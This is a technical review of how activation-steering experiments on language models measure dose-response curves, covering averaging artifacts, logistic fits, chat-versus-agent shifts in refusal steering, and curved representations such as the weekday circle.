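In *Characterizing heterogeneous single-cell dose responses computationally and experimentally using threshold inhibition surfaces*, Kinnunen, Humphries and colleagues (2024) simulated four populations of 1,000 cancer cells exposed to a drug. The cells were similar in the first population, varied widely in the second, formed two distinct groups in the third, and included a small resistant group in the fourth. The four mean curves were almost identical. In another simulation, where most cells had steep curves, the slope fitted to the mean matched fewer than 5% of the cells. When Kinnunen and colleagues measured real breast cancer cells one at a time, about 10% had a midpoint dose more than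 ten times that of the population.

Their remedy is to choose a cut-off, such as 60% of a cell's original activity, and plot the share of cells past it at each dose. Repeating this with several cut-offs would also help in steering experiments. If every prompt jumps from 0 to 1, the share of prompts above 0.2 equals the share above 0.8 at every dose, so the curves coincide. If the prompts respond gradually, they pass 0.2 at a lower dose than 0.8, and the curves separate.

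Psychologists have the same problem with learning curves. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* recounts an early warning by Estes that a mean curve could come from an infinite variety of individual curves. Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022), in *Slow or sudden*, describe how averaging across animals that learn suddenly, but at different times, produces a gradual group curve. They suggest aligning the curves at the point where each animal reaches a set level of performance before averaging them.

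An experimenter can line up response curves at each prompt's threshold before averaging them. With noisy data, this adds a small artificial jump to the mean, because the reading at the first crossing is by definition above the chosen level and the one before it is below. The problem is minor for logits and more serious for sampled text. It is safer to plot the individual curves as thin lines behind the mean, with a histogram of the thresholds beside them.

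### Inputs that move in the wrong direction

Averaging also hides prompts whose response falls while most others rise. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked for such prompts in Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. They used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions. Each set was about one behaviour, such as preferring immediate rewards, and each question had one answer that matched the behaviour and one that didn't. For each set, they built a steering vector from average activations and added it at seven doses from −1.5 to 1.5. The response, m, was the logit of the matching answer minus the logit of the other.

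They call the slope of the best-fit straight line through the seven responses the steerability. Because the doses are symmetrical around zero, it equals

steerability = Σ α·m(α) / Σ α²

and Σ α² is 7 for these doses. If a question's logit difference jumps from −2 to 2 between doses 0 and 0.5 and is otherwise flat, its steerability is 12/7, or about 1.7. A question whose logit difference rises steadily by 1.7 per unit of dose gets the same score, so steerability can't separate a jump from a gradual rise. *CBMAS* (2026) adds that the narrow range of doses in earlier steering evaluations leaves open whether models tip from one behaviour to another.

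The steerability (slope) of a mean curve is the mean of the individual steerabilities, so a score of 0.5 could come from 100 questions that all score 0.5, or from 75 that score 1 and 25 that score −1. Tan and colleagues therefore computed the score for each question separately. The scores varied widely within every set and included negative values. In several sets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions. Some sets had two separate clusters of scores, with the mean between them.

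Part of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues had balanced the examples so that the matching answer was "A" as often as "B", or "Yes" as often as "No". Steering still worked better for one letter or word than for the other, and which one it was differed between sets. This bias could reverse the response to some questions. For example, if the behaviour itself contributes 0.3 to the slope, and a bias towards "B" adds 0.8 when "B" is the matching answer and subtracts 0.8 when "A" is, the two slopes are 1.1 and −0.5. The mean is 0.3, but steering moves half of the questions the wrong way. In the real data, these format effects explained much of the variation in some sets and little of it in others.

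In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun investigates why some behaviours are easier to steer than others, using 36 of these question sets and the same Llama model. Braun counts a question as reversed if a dose of 1 lowers its logit difference. Judging reversal by the slope can give a different result. For example, a question whose logit difference rises by 1 at a dose of 1 and by 3 at a dose of −1 isn't reversed on Braun's count, but may well have a negative slope.

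Two properties of the training activations predicted how well steering worked. The first is how closely the difference within each pair of examples aligns with the average difference, which is the steering vector. Suppose three pairs differ by (2, 0) and a fourth by (−2, 0). The average is (1, 0), which points the wrong way for the fourth pair. The cosines with the average are 1, 1, 1 and −1, so their mean is 0.5. Sets with a higher mean cosine had larger steering effects and fewer reversed questions.

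The second property is how well the steering direction separates the two kinds of example. Braun measures this by projecting the activations onto that direction and calculating

d′ = |difference between the two means| / √(average of the two variances)

If the means are 4 apart and both groups have a standard deviation of 2, d′ is 2. Again, sets with higher d′ were easier to steer.

Collecting more examples probably wouldn't fix the unreliable vectors. For most sets, a vector from 150 pairs already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one from 500. Changing the training prompts didn't help much either. Seven prompt formats gave vectors that pointed in different directions but performed similarly, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same sets. Braun concludes that a single straight direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents some behaviours. The results fit that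 conclusion, but both predictors compare whole sets of questions in one model. A low average cosine doesn't show which questions will reverse, or that a curved representation is the reason.

Effects also vary between models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. One method uses function vectors, which are sums of the average outputs of selected attention heads, to make a model perform a task, such as giving antonyms, without examples in the prompt. They tried these vectors at every layer and at strengths from 0.5 to 64. Across the three methods, several model families showed no improvement or got worse, even after extensive tuning. A badly chosen dose is unlikely to explain these failures, because choosing the best of many settings normally makes a method look better.

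### The four-parameter logistic curve

To compare whole curves, researchers need to describe each with a few numbers. Pharmacologists usually fit a four-parameter logistic curve, which Kinnunen and colleagues also use:

r(α) = ceiling + (floor − ceiling) / (1 + (α / midpoint)ⁿ)

At a dose of zero, the denominator is 1 and the response equals the floor. At the midpoint dose, the denominator is 2 and the response is halfway between the floor and the ceiling. At very high doses, the fraction approaches zero and the response approaches the ceiling.

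The exponent n sets the steepness. The curve reaches 10% of the effect when (α / midpoint)ⁿ is 1/9 and 90% when it is 9, so the dose must increase by a factor of 81^(1/n) to go from 10% to 90%. That factor is 81 when n is 1, 9 when n is 2, and 3 when n is 4. The ERK response has a factor of 39, which corresponds to an n of about 1.2.

The formula assumes that the response depends on ratios of dose rather than differences. The invented vector P shows why this can be a problem. It has a floor of 0, a ceiling of 80 cheerful replies and a midpoint of 6. Its response is 10 at dose 4 and 70 at dose 8, so moving two units from the midpoint in either direction changes the response by 30. The formula fits the first reading with n = 4.8 and the second with n = 6.8, so no single n fits both. A logistic curve in the dose itself, like the one Bigelow and colleagues use, fits both readings and also works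 for negative doses.

Potency is the curve's position on the dose axis, and efficacy is its height from floor to ceiling. A change in potency alone multiplies the dose needed for each level of response by a constant factor, while a change in efficacy alone multiplies the effect at every dose by a constant factor. If two curves both reach 100% of replies, they have the same measured efficacy, even if one vector could have had a larger effect on a measure with a higher maximum.

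A ratio of effects at one dose mixes these properties. Suppose a vector has the same floor, ceiling and slope (n = 4) in two settings, but its midpoint is 4 in the first and 6 in the second. The effect in the second setting is 0.24 times as large at dose 3, 0.60 times at dose 6 and 0.95 times at dose 12. The ratio changes with dose even though the second setting always needs 1.5 times the dose to produce the same effect, which is the change in potency.

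If the slopes differ too, the ratio can cross 1. In the next invented example, both curves run from 0% to 100%. The chat curve has a midpoint of 6 and n = 2, and the agent curve has a midpoint of 7 and n = 6.

| Dose | Effect in chat | Effect in agent | Agent divided by chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31% | 3% | 0.11 |
| 6 | 50% | 28% | 0.57 |
| 8 | 64% | 69% | 1.08 |
| 10 | 74% | 89% | 1.22 |
| 14 | 84% | 98% | 1.17 |

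Someone who tests only one dose would conclude that the agent format almost cancels the steering if they chose dose 4, but that it makes steering stronger if they chose dose 10.

### The same vector in chat and in an agent

Pinto (2026), in *Present but Rescaled*, ran into this problem with real models. The first version, from July 2026, measured how steering changes the rate at which models refuse requests, both in ordinary chat and in a tool-using agent. It reported the ratio of the agent effect to the chat effect, using one dose for some models and a few doses for others. Steering appeared to have a larger effect in the agent than in chat for Gemma-2-9B, with a ratio of 2.00, and a smaller one for Yi-1.5-9B, with a ratio of 0.43.

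Pinto later replaced that version with one based on wider sweeps, in which the ratio crossed 1 within the same model. Opposite changes in potency could also produce similar ratios. Pinto paired readings from a model that needed a higher dose in the agent with readings from models that needed a lower one. In 9 of the 80 pairs, the ratios were too close to tell apart.

The later version instead fits a logistic curve in each setting and subtracts the chat midpoint from the agent midpoint, so a negative shift means the agent needed a lower dose. It covers eight combinations of model and steering direction, across six models. The task instruction is identical in both settings, but the agent prompt is three to five times as long. Only the chat prompt includes an instruction that encourages compliance, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the agent format. The table gives the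 six combinations that passed Pinto's checks.

| Model | Steered towards | Midpoint shift | Bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | more refusals | +1.013 | +0.777 to +1.273 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | more refusals | −0.237 | −1.303 to +0.818 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | more refusals | −12.368 | −13.726 to −10.876 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | fewer refusals | −10.855 | −15.814 to −4.614 |
| OLMo-2-7B | fewer refusals | −5.497 | −7.851 to −3.175 |
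| Gemma-3-12B | more refusals | −886.066 | −945.445 to −806.491 |

A difference in the length of the hidden states can't explain why Llama's midpoint rose. In the five combinations that Pinto checked, the states were 9% to 14% shorter in the agent, so a given dose was a relatively larger edit, which would lower the midpoint in every model.

The evidence that shifts can go in either direction is weak, however, because only Llama's shift was positive. When Pinto refitted the curves under a stricter rule for excluding high doses, Llama's shift became +1.352, with an interval that includes zero (−0.034 to +1.587). The selection rules also made positive shifts harder to observe than negative ones, so the observed rate of one in six is not an estimate of how common positive shifts are.

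Gemma's shift is about 70 times as large as Qwen2.5-7B's in raw numbers, but the two models' doses have no common unit. Dividing each shift by the highest dose tested removes the unit and gives 22% for Gemma and 8% for Llama. Taking the ratio of midpoints also removes it, and Llama's midpoint dose was about 1.2 times as high in the agent as in chat.

Pinto also tried to create a common unit by dividing each chat midpoint by the typical length of the model's hidden states. Across the first five combinations, the largest result was 2.7 times the smallest, well within the tenfold limit Pinto had set in advance. Adding Gemma raised the ratio to about 22. The raw midpoints differed by a factor of 479, so dividing by length removed most of the difference between models but not enough to make their doses comparable.

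Gemma's result also contradicted a written prediction. Pinto had found a measurement, taken before the model generates any text, that perfectly ranked the earlier models by their shifts, and used it to predict that Gemma would have the most positive shift. Gemma's shift was strongly negative. A perfect ranking of four or five models can easily arise by chance, especially when the researcher has looked at several candidate measurements.

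### Why the curves don't simply slide

A single midpoint shift describes the whole change only if the curve slides along the dose axis without changing shape. In that case, the shifts at 25% and 75% of the response would be equal. Pinto compared the two and rejected the hypothesis that they were equal.

Under Bigelow and colleagues' formula, a change of context moves the curve sideways by the same dose at every level of response. The agent format didn't have that effect, at least in these experiments. But Bigelow and colleagues varied the number of examples in the prompt, not its format, so their formula may still hold for the kind of change they tested.

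The test doesn't rule out a pure change in potency. If an agent needed exactly twice the chat dose at every level of response, chat doses of 3 and 6 would become 6 and 12. The shift would be 3 at one level and 6 at the other, so the test would reject a constant shift even though the dose had only been rescaled.

Pinto also compared two models of the change, one that moves the curve along the dose axis and one that stretches it vertically. The horizontal model fitted better in all five combinations tested, but its advantage was no longer clear in two of them after Pinto dropped the highest doses. A horizontal change can also stretch the dose axis unevenly, as the theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues allows.

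The size of the shift also depends on the type of curve fitted, and it varied by up to a factor of three across the types Pinto tried. The four-parameter logistic fit best in only one of five combinations. The direction of a shift is therefore better established than its exact size.

### What makes a midpoint trustworthy

The doses have to lie on both sides of the midpoint. Pinto requires at least five doses in both settings, with the highest at least four times the lowest. In the data from the earlier version, only 1 of 25 combinations met this rule. Counting doses isn't enough, though, because the extra doses may be too far from the midpoint to help locate it. In one case that narrowly failed, the response was 72% at dose 4 and 0% at doses 8, 12, 16 and 32. The midpoint lay somewhere between 4 and 8, so another dose above 8 would have satisfied the rule without narrowing that range.

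The outputs also have to be coherent around the midpoint. In one of the two combinations that Pinto excluded, OLMo-2-7B steered towards more refusals, the agent's response fell once the text broke down. A logistic curve can't rise and then fall, so the fitted curve followed the fall and put the midpoint between doses 30 and 43. This gave a shift of +20.4, while reading the halfway point directly from the data gave −3.6.

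The fitting code made this worse. At dose 43 only 2 of the 200 agent replies were coherent, too few for the code to calculate an uncertainty. The code instead gave that point the smallest uncertainty it allowed, and therefore the most weight in the fit.

Pinto leaves out incoherent replies before fitting, but this only partly solves the problem because it changes which requests the curve describes. If 100 of 200 replies are coherent and 90 of those are refusals, the refusal rate is 90% among coherent replies but 45% overall. Pinto also fits a second curve to the share of coherent replies and checks that the behavioural midpoint comes before the dose at which coherence has half collapsed. This clearly held in 9 of 10 cases, and the tenth was undecided.

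To estimate the uncertainty, the experimenter should resample whole items, not individual readings. Pinto draws 200 requests at random with replacement from the original 200, keeping all of each request's responses, at every dose and in both settings. Pinto then refits both curves, records the difference between their midpoints, and repeats the procedure 10,000 times. Resampling each reading separately would treat seven responses to one request as unrelated observations, which would usually make the confidence interval too narrow.

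Even a correct interval covers only the variation between requests. Pinto's models always chose the most likely next token, so the interval doesn't include the randomness of sampled text. It also doesn't show how much the midpoint would change with another steering vector or a differently worded agent prompt.

Always choosing the most likely token also means that each request gets one yes-or-no result at each dose. Pinto's curves are therefore averages of all-or-none responses, as in the example of ten prompts with evenly spread thresholds. If each request switches only once, a shallow curve means that the thresholds vary widely, but it doesn't show whether the model's internal state changes gradually. The midpoint is then roughly the median threshold, which could stay the same even if half of the requests needed a higher dose in the agent than in chat and half needed a lower one. Because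 the same requests appear in both settings, plotting each request's threshold in chat against its threshold in the agent would reveal such a split.

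## Straight paths through curved representations

A response curve for a single prompt can jump because of the path the hidden state takes, even if the model's mechanism is gradual. Most of the sweeps so far moved the state in a straight line from one recorded state to another. If the model stores a variable along a curve, that line leaves the curve just after dose 0 and returns only at dose 1. The states in between may not represent any value of the variable.

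### The weekday circle

The days of the week are the standard example of a curved representation. Sunday is as close to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday, but a straight line would put the first and last days of the week at opposite ends. A circle can space all neighbouring days equally, and it takes up only two of the thousands of dimensions in a hidden state.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found circles of this kind for both days and months in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. To test whether models use the circles, they gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems such as "Two days from Monday is". At the token for the starting day, they moved the state to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the state with its average over all the problems. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as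 patching the whole state. They also tried 100 angles at distances from zero to twice the circle's radius, and concluded that Mistral 7B reads the day from the angle.

### From Monday to Thursday

If the seven days of the week are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, neighbours are 51.4° apart, with Monday at 0° and Thursday at 154.3°. The midpoint of the straight line between Monday and Thursday is cos(77.1°) = 0.22 from the centre, so the line passes close to the centre, and little of it is near Tuesday or Wednesday.

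| Nearest day | Share of the arc | Share of the straight path |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Tuesday | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Wednesday | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Thursday | 0.17 | 0.36 |

If the answer depends only on the angle, a straight sweep in steps of 0.1 gives Tuesday only at a dose of 0.4 and Wednesday only at 0.6. A sweep in steps of 0.25 goes from Monday to Thursday with only a tie between Tuesday and Wednesday at 0.5.

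Near the centre, the state also carries little information about which day it is. Suppose each day's logit is five times the state's projection onto that day's direction. Tuesday and Wednesday then each have a probability of 0.48 halfway along the arc, but only 0.29 halfway along the straight line, where the other five days share the remaining 0.42. Normalisation doesn't fix this, because it rescales the whole hidden state, and the circle may be only a small part of it.

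### Why slerp misses Tuesday

Slerp, the constant-speed arc between two directions, follows the weekday circle exactly if the circle's centre is the zero vector. If the circle has radius 1 and the seven states share a component of length 5 at right angles to it, Monday and Thursday are only 22° apart as seen from the zero vector. The slerp path stays in the plane containing the zero vector and the two endpoints, so it bulges along the shared component rather than towards Tuesday. At its midpoint, the path is only 0.23 from the circle's centre, measured in the circle's plane.

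Subtracting the centre before slerp and adding it back afterwards solves this problem if the experimenter knows where the centre is. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, show that the centre moves with the context. They took web excerpts that ended in a weekday and replaced that day with each of the other six. In Llama-3.1-8B, changing the preceding text mostly shifted all seven states together, without rotating them. States for the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were 0.90 of the radius apart. Subtracting each excerpt's average over the seven days reduced the scatter to 0.23. The centre should therefore be the average over seven versions of the same prompt. Even then, slerp is an approximation, because the angle between neighbouring days varied from 44° to 60°.

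### Fitting a curve through averages

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, fitted the curve to recorded states instead of assuming a perfect circle. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?", along with similar ones about months, letters and ages. They saved the hidden state at layer 28 and the last token, and built each curve in three steps:

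1. Keep the 64 directions along which the states vary most.
2. Average all the states from questions with the same answer. "Two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both contribute to the average for Wednesday.
3. Join the averages in order with a cubic spline, a smooth curve that passes exactly through each one. The curve is a closed loop for days and months, and has two ends for letters and ages.

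They then moved the state from one average to another through 50 points, either along the curve or in a straight line, and recorded the probability of every possible answer.

Along the curve, the dose is the fraction of the angle (for days and months) or of the sequence (for letters and ages) that has been covered. Equal steps in dose therefore may not move the hidden state equal distances. If the averages for two neighbouring ages are unusually far apart, each step moves the state farther between them, and this alone can make the response look steeper.

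To score how natural the outputs were, Wurgaft and colleagues also fitted a curve through the model's average output probabilities for each answer. The distance between two output distributions p and q is

−log Σ √(p_i q_i)

where the sum runs over the possible answers, plus one category for all other tokens. Identical distributions have a distance of 0. For two answers with probabilities of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1), the sum is 0.894 and the distance is 0.11. At each of the 50 points, the researchers took the distance to the nearest point on the output curve, and they added up the results.

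| Task | Along the curve | Straight line | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 2.7 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 3.0 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 2.9 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 2.6 |

The straight path scored about 2.8 times worse on average. The ratios are similar, but the departures from natural outputs differ in size. The weekday total of 0.93 over 50 points averages about 0.02 per point, so the outputs on the straight path were typically close to natural ones. The average for ages is 0.27 per point.

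The curved and straight paths differ more clearly in the plotted probabilities. Along the curve, the most probable answer moved from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday in turn. On the straight path, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, which Wurgaft and colleagues call "teleportation". Near its midpoint, unrelated tokens sometimes received more probability than any single answer.

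The distance score can't detect such jumps. If the output stayed at Monday's usual distribution for half of the doses and then switched to Thursday's, every point would lie on the output curve and the total distance would be 0. The score measures only how far the intermediate outputs are from that curve, so the plots are needed to check whether they come in order.

### An unmatched comparison

On the curve, Wurgaft and colleagues changed only the 64 chosen directions and kept the rest of each prompt's own state, whereas on the straight path they replaced the whole state with a point between two averages. Some of the difference in results could therefore come from losing information about the prompt on the straight path.

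In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) confined both paths to 64 directions, and the gap almost vanished. In the instruction-tuned version of the same model, the weekday scores were 0.1014 for the line and 0.1011 for the spline. The line scored slightly better for months and ages, and the spline for letters.

This isn't a fair test of the original result either, because neither path steered the model well. In the weekday task, a weekday was the most likely token at only 4% to 5% of the points, and only 29% of the paths ended with the intended day ranked first. The spline did lead the model through 95% of the intermediate ages, so it kept the values in order even where it didn't improve the score. A better comparison would use the original prompts and replace the same part of the state on both paths. Until then, the factor of 2.8 is an uncertain measure of the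 curve's own contribution.

### Working backwards from the outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the search in reverse. They chose 20 evenly spaced points on the output curve and looked for hidden states that would produce those outputs. The search began on the straight line between the two averages and had no access to the curve through the hidden states, but it still moved towards that curve. An R² of 1 would mean the path it found lay exactly on the curve.

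| Task | Path found from outputs | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.47 | 0.24 |

This result doesn't depend on how much of the state the straight path replaced, so it supports the link between hidden states and outputs more directly. However, for months, letters and ages, the search included a small penalty on changes in the vector's length. Because vectors on a straight path are shorter in the middle, the penalty alone would push the path outwards. The weekday search had no penalty and still reached 0.77.

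### A grid of words and a car on a hill

Some variables, such as position on a grid, need a surface. In another experiment by Wurgaft and colleagues, the prompt was a long random walk over a 5 × 5 grid with an arbitrary noun at each position. A model that has read enough of the walk predicts nouns next to the current position, so it has learned the grid's layout from the prompt. The researchers fitted a surface through the average state for each position. Moving along one coordinate of this surface shifted the predictions up or down the grid without moving them sideways. Along straight paths, the predictions again jumped from one end to the other.

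The researchers also trained a small network to predict the next frame of a video in which a car tries to climb out of a valley. The car's position is continuous, so intermediate positions certainly exist. Along the fitted curve, the predicted frames showed the car moving smoothly up the hill. Along the straight path, they showed a blurred or ambiguous car that then jumped to its destination. The frames are better evidence than the position probabilities, because the researchers calculated those probabilities from the state's distance to the averages that define the curve.

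### A belief with the wrong spread

A straight path can also produce a correct response on one measure and a wrong one on another. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. Hidden states for distributions with means from 300 to 700 and a standard deviation of 100 formed a smooth curve.

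The researchers then steered last-layer states from a mean of 300 towards 700. On the straight path, outputs with a mean of 500 had far too large a spread. Following a spline through the averages kept the standard deviation close to 100. Plotting only the mean against the dose would not have revealed the problem with the straight path.

Averaging need not make the distribution too wide. If we ignore normalisation, a last-layer state halfway between two others produces the average of their logits. For exact normal distributions, the log-probability is a parabola, and averaging the parabolas centred on 300 and 700 gives one centred on 500 with the same standard deviation. The model's logits must depart from that ideal, perhaps because they level off far from the mean. Suppose they never drop more than 4 below the peak. The averaged logit is then −2 at both 300 (from 0 and −4) and 500 (from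 −2 and −2), so the two numbers are equally likely and the distribution is too wide.

The model's predictions can also widen without an edit. When the numbers in the prompt switched abruptly from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the predictions widened, then narrowed again over about 300 tokens. The straight path leaves the curve of states with a standard deviation of 100, but it might pass close to the states the model goes through after such a switch. A hidden state that is off this curve can still lie on another one.

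### Shortest paths and learned curves

Wurgaft and colleagues describe straight and curved paths as shortest paths under different definitions of distance. For a small step s from a hidden state h, the length is

√(sᵀ G(h) s)

where the matrix G sets the cost of moving in each direction. If G is the identity matrix everywhere, this is ordinary length, and the shortest path is a straight line. If G is larger where natural states are rare, the shortest path makes a detour through regions where they are common, as the fitted curve does. A third choice is G = JᵀJ, where J records how fast the square root of each output probability changes with each number in h. (In practice, the researchers add a small constant so that no direction is free.) The length of a step is then the distance it moves the output.

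The third definition is useful for finding a path but not for setting the dose. If equal doses are defined as equal distances in output, the output changes at a constant rate by definition, and the response curve can't show a jump.

Oozeer and colleagues trained a small network to approximate output distance. Their method needs a list of possible answers, such as the seven weekdays, but not their order or the correct answer to each prompt. Its shortest paths produced much more natural outputs than the 64-direction paths for weekdays (0.0085 against 0.101, where lower is more natural) and months (0.046 against 0.112), but less natural ones for letters and ages. On weekdays, calculating output distance exactly gave almost the same paths as the trained network. The comparison with the other two paths is uneven because the learned path replaces the whole state and they don't, which is the opposite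 of the imbalance in Wurgaft and colleagues' experiment. Versions of the learned method confined to 64 directions failed to steer the model at all.

Image generators offer a more direct way to learn the curve, since a prompt can ask for an intermediate value. Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, prompted the image model FLUX.1 for straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair, each time starting from the same random noise. They fitted a curve γ(z) to the resulting activations, along with a function e(x) that gives an activation x its position z on the curve. The edit at dose α is

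x′ = x + γ(e(x) + α) − γ(e(x))

If the curve is a straight line, γ(z) = c + zw, the edit reduces to x + αw, which is ordinary steering. Otherwise, the same dose moves different activations in different directions.

With ordinary steering, the hair stayed straight over much of the dose range and then suddenly curled. Steering along the learned curve produced wavy hair in between. Butt and colleagues fitted both methods to the same five levels. The curve's predicted direction of change had a cosine of 0.88 with the actual change, compared with 0.20 for the straight line's. For a person's age, where the states lay closer to a straight line, ordinary steering still reached the target, and the two methods differed mainly in how smoothly they got there.

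### Steps that remain on the curve

These results mean that a jump along a straight path may be caused by the path rather than the model's mechanism. A model could represent an ordered variable and respond to it gradually, yet appear to switch between two values because the straight line passes quickly through the values in between. This could explain some of the jumps between stable regions, but it is hard to test with pairs such as "realized he was" and "realized he had", since nobody knows which states should lie between them.

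Gupta and colleagues show that following the curve doesn't always remove the jumps. They used prompts such as "On Monday, she missed her train" and moved the weekday token's state around the fitted circle at constant speed. When they edited layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days, but the response was much smoother when they edited layer 28. They found the same contrast with Wurgaft and colleagues' questions. The transitions in the original experiment may therefore have been smooth largely because the edit was made at a late layer, with only a few layers left to sharpen the response.

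To check that the steps didn't depend on the size of the edits, they measured how strongly a tiny movement around the circle affected a later layer. The effect was 3.7 times as large at points between days as at the days themselves in Llama, 6.7 times in Mistral 7B, and 1.3 times in GPT-2 XL. Ignoring the logits of the weekday names reduced the pattern in Llama's outputs but didn't remove it.

The straight path and the later layers seem to cause different features of the response. A straight path can skip Tuesday and Wednesday. The curve passes through the days in order, but the layers after an early edit still turn steady movement along it into abrupt steps, one per day. To find out which of the two causes a particular jump, an experimenter can sweep both paths between the same endpoints, at the same layer, replacing the same part of the state. If the jump disappears on the curve, the straight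 path caused it. If it remains, the later layers are the more likely cause, although the fitted curve could also be wrong.

### Between Monday and Tuesday

The fitted curve could be wrong between the averages, because researchers only know where it should be at the averages themselves. With seven days, nearly all of the curve is interpolated. The output curve is also interpolated, so between two days the naturalness score compares the output of an interpolated state with a point on an interpolated output curve. With 91 ages, the averages are close together, so the choice of spline matters less.

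Positions between two days on the circle may also represent nothing. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" and "very late" moved a day's state slightly towards the previous or next day, and took this as a sign that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shifts, but these were at most about 6°, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the state halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted train time by less than 0.02 hours, while an edit of the same length along a separate early–late direction changed it by one to two hours.

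When prompts left the day uncertain, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the states moved towards the circle's centre instead of around the circle, so they didn't fill the gaps between days either. For days two or three apart, the states stayed close to the direction of one day or the other. A straight path also moves inwards, so its interior isn't entirely unlike the states the model produces, but its midpoint generally lies between the two days' directions.

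Days may be a special case because they have only seven separate values. Temperature and colour are continuous, and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) sweeps both in Llama-3.1-8B. It divides each range into 5 to 10 bins and joins the average states of neighbouring bins with straight lines, which avoids having to choose a spline. The edits are at layer 19, and repeating them at layer 2 would test whether the steps that Gupta and colleagues found also occur for continuous quantities.

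Natural outputs matter to someone who wants to control a model, but an experimenter may learn more from a state the model rarely produces. By deliberately moving states off the circle, Engels and colleagues learned that the answer depends on the angle.

### When a straight line is enough

On a circle of radius r, the midpoint of a straight line between two points an angle θ apart misses the circle by

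r(1 − cos(θ/2)) ≈ rθ²/8

with θ in radians in the approximation, which holds for small angles. Halving the angle cuts the error to about a quarter. Between Monday and Thursday the line misses by 0.78r, but between Monday and Tuesday it misses by only 0.10r. A straight path between neighbouring values can therefore be adequate even when the whole representation is strongly curved.

An experimenter who has states for intermediate values can check for curvature before running a sweep. Butt and colleagues take the displacement from the first average to an intermediate one and calculate the fraction of its length that is perpendicular to the line between the endpoints. The fraction is 0 if the averages lie on a straight line. On the ideal weekday circle, with Monday and Thursday as endpoints, it is 0.78 for Tuesday and 0.43 for Wednesday. In FLUX.1 it was above 0.4 for every intermediate level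 of every concept, and usually above 0.7. A high value doesn't prove that a straight sweep will give misleading results, because later layers may not respond to the directions in which the averages bend away from the line.

Many steering experiments have no intermediate averages to check. A refusal vector, for example, usually comes from only two sets of prompts. Wurgaft and colleagues leave concepts such as refusal and sycophancy to future work. With only two averages, there is no evidence of a curve, so a straight line is a reasonable default.

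## Edited states the model never produces on its own

Almost any edit can create a hidden state that real inputs rarely produce, such as the middle of a straight path between the representations of two weekdays. The later layers still turn this state into an output, but they may do so using parts of the network that are inactive on real inputs. In that case, the response curve accurately describes the edited network but is misleading about how the model normally works.

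Grant and colleagues call an edited state divergent if it lies outside the natural states of the class it is meant to imitate. This definition suits a full-strength edit, but in a dose sweep even the unedited state at dose 0 would count as divergent, because it still belongs to the original class. At intermediate doses, it makes more sense to compare the edited state with natural states of every class.

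### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Divergence is harmless to many claims when the later layers ignore it. A weight matrix W ignores a vector v if Wv = 0, because then

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

These vectors make up the null space of W, which can be very large. A feed-forward layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions of its neuron activity don't affect its output. Grant and colleagues extend the idea to any later computation. A change belongs to the behavioural null space if adding it to every state in a chosen set leaves the output the same. For instance, if the later layers depend only on a coordinate's sign, changing its size can leave the output the same.

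Pernicious divergence works through a hidden pathway. This is a neuron, direction or circuit that is inactive on natural states in a given context but influences the output when the edit activates it. The edit may still produce the expected answer, and the experimenter then credits the wrong mechanism. Grant and colleagues also describe dormant changes, which have no visible effect in some contexts but alter the output in others.

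How much harm a divergence does depends on the claim. It matters which neurons make a chatbot more cheerful if a researcher claims to have found where the model represents cheerfulness, but not if the goal is only to make it more cheerful. Even a change in the null space can mislead a researcher who studies single neurons, because it alters what individual neurons contribute while leaving the layer's total output unchanged.

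### How common edits leave the natural states

Swapping a single coordinate between two natural states can produce a state the model never produces on its own. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin. Replacing the first coordinate of (0, r) with that of (r, 0) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, at 1.41r from the centre. In a dose sweep, the edited state is (αr, r), at a distance of r√(1 + α²) from the centre, so any dose α above zero puts it outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that the only convex shapes without this problem are boxes whose sides are parallel to the axes.

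They then tested three methods on language models. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they added the difference between the average states for two conditions, and separately replaced 2,000 states with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. They also applied a version of distributed alignment search (DAS) to a 7-billion-parameter model. DAS trains a direction or subspace so that swapping this part of the state between two runs changes the output as a hypothesis predicts.

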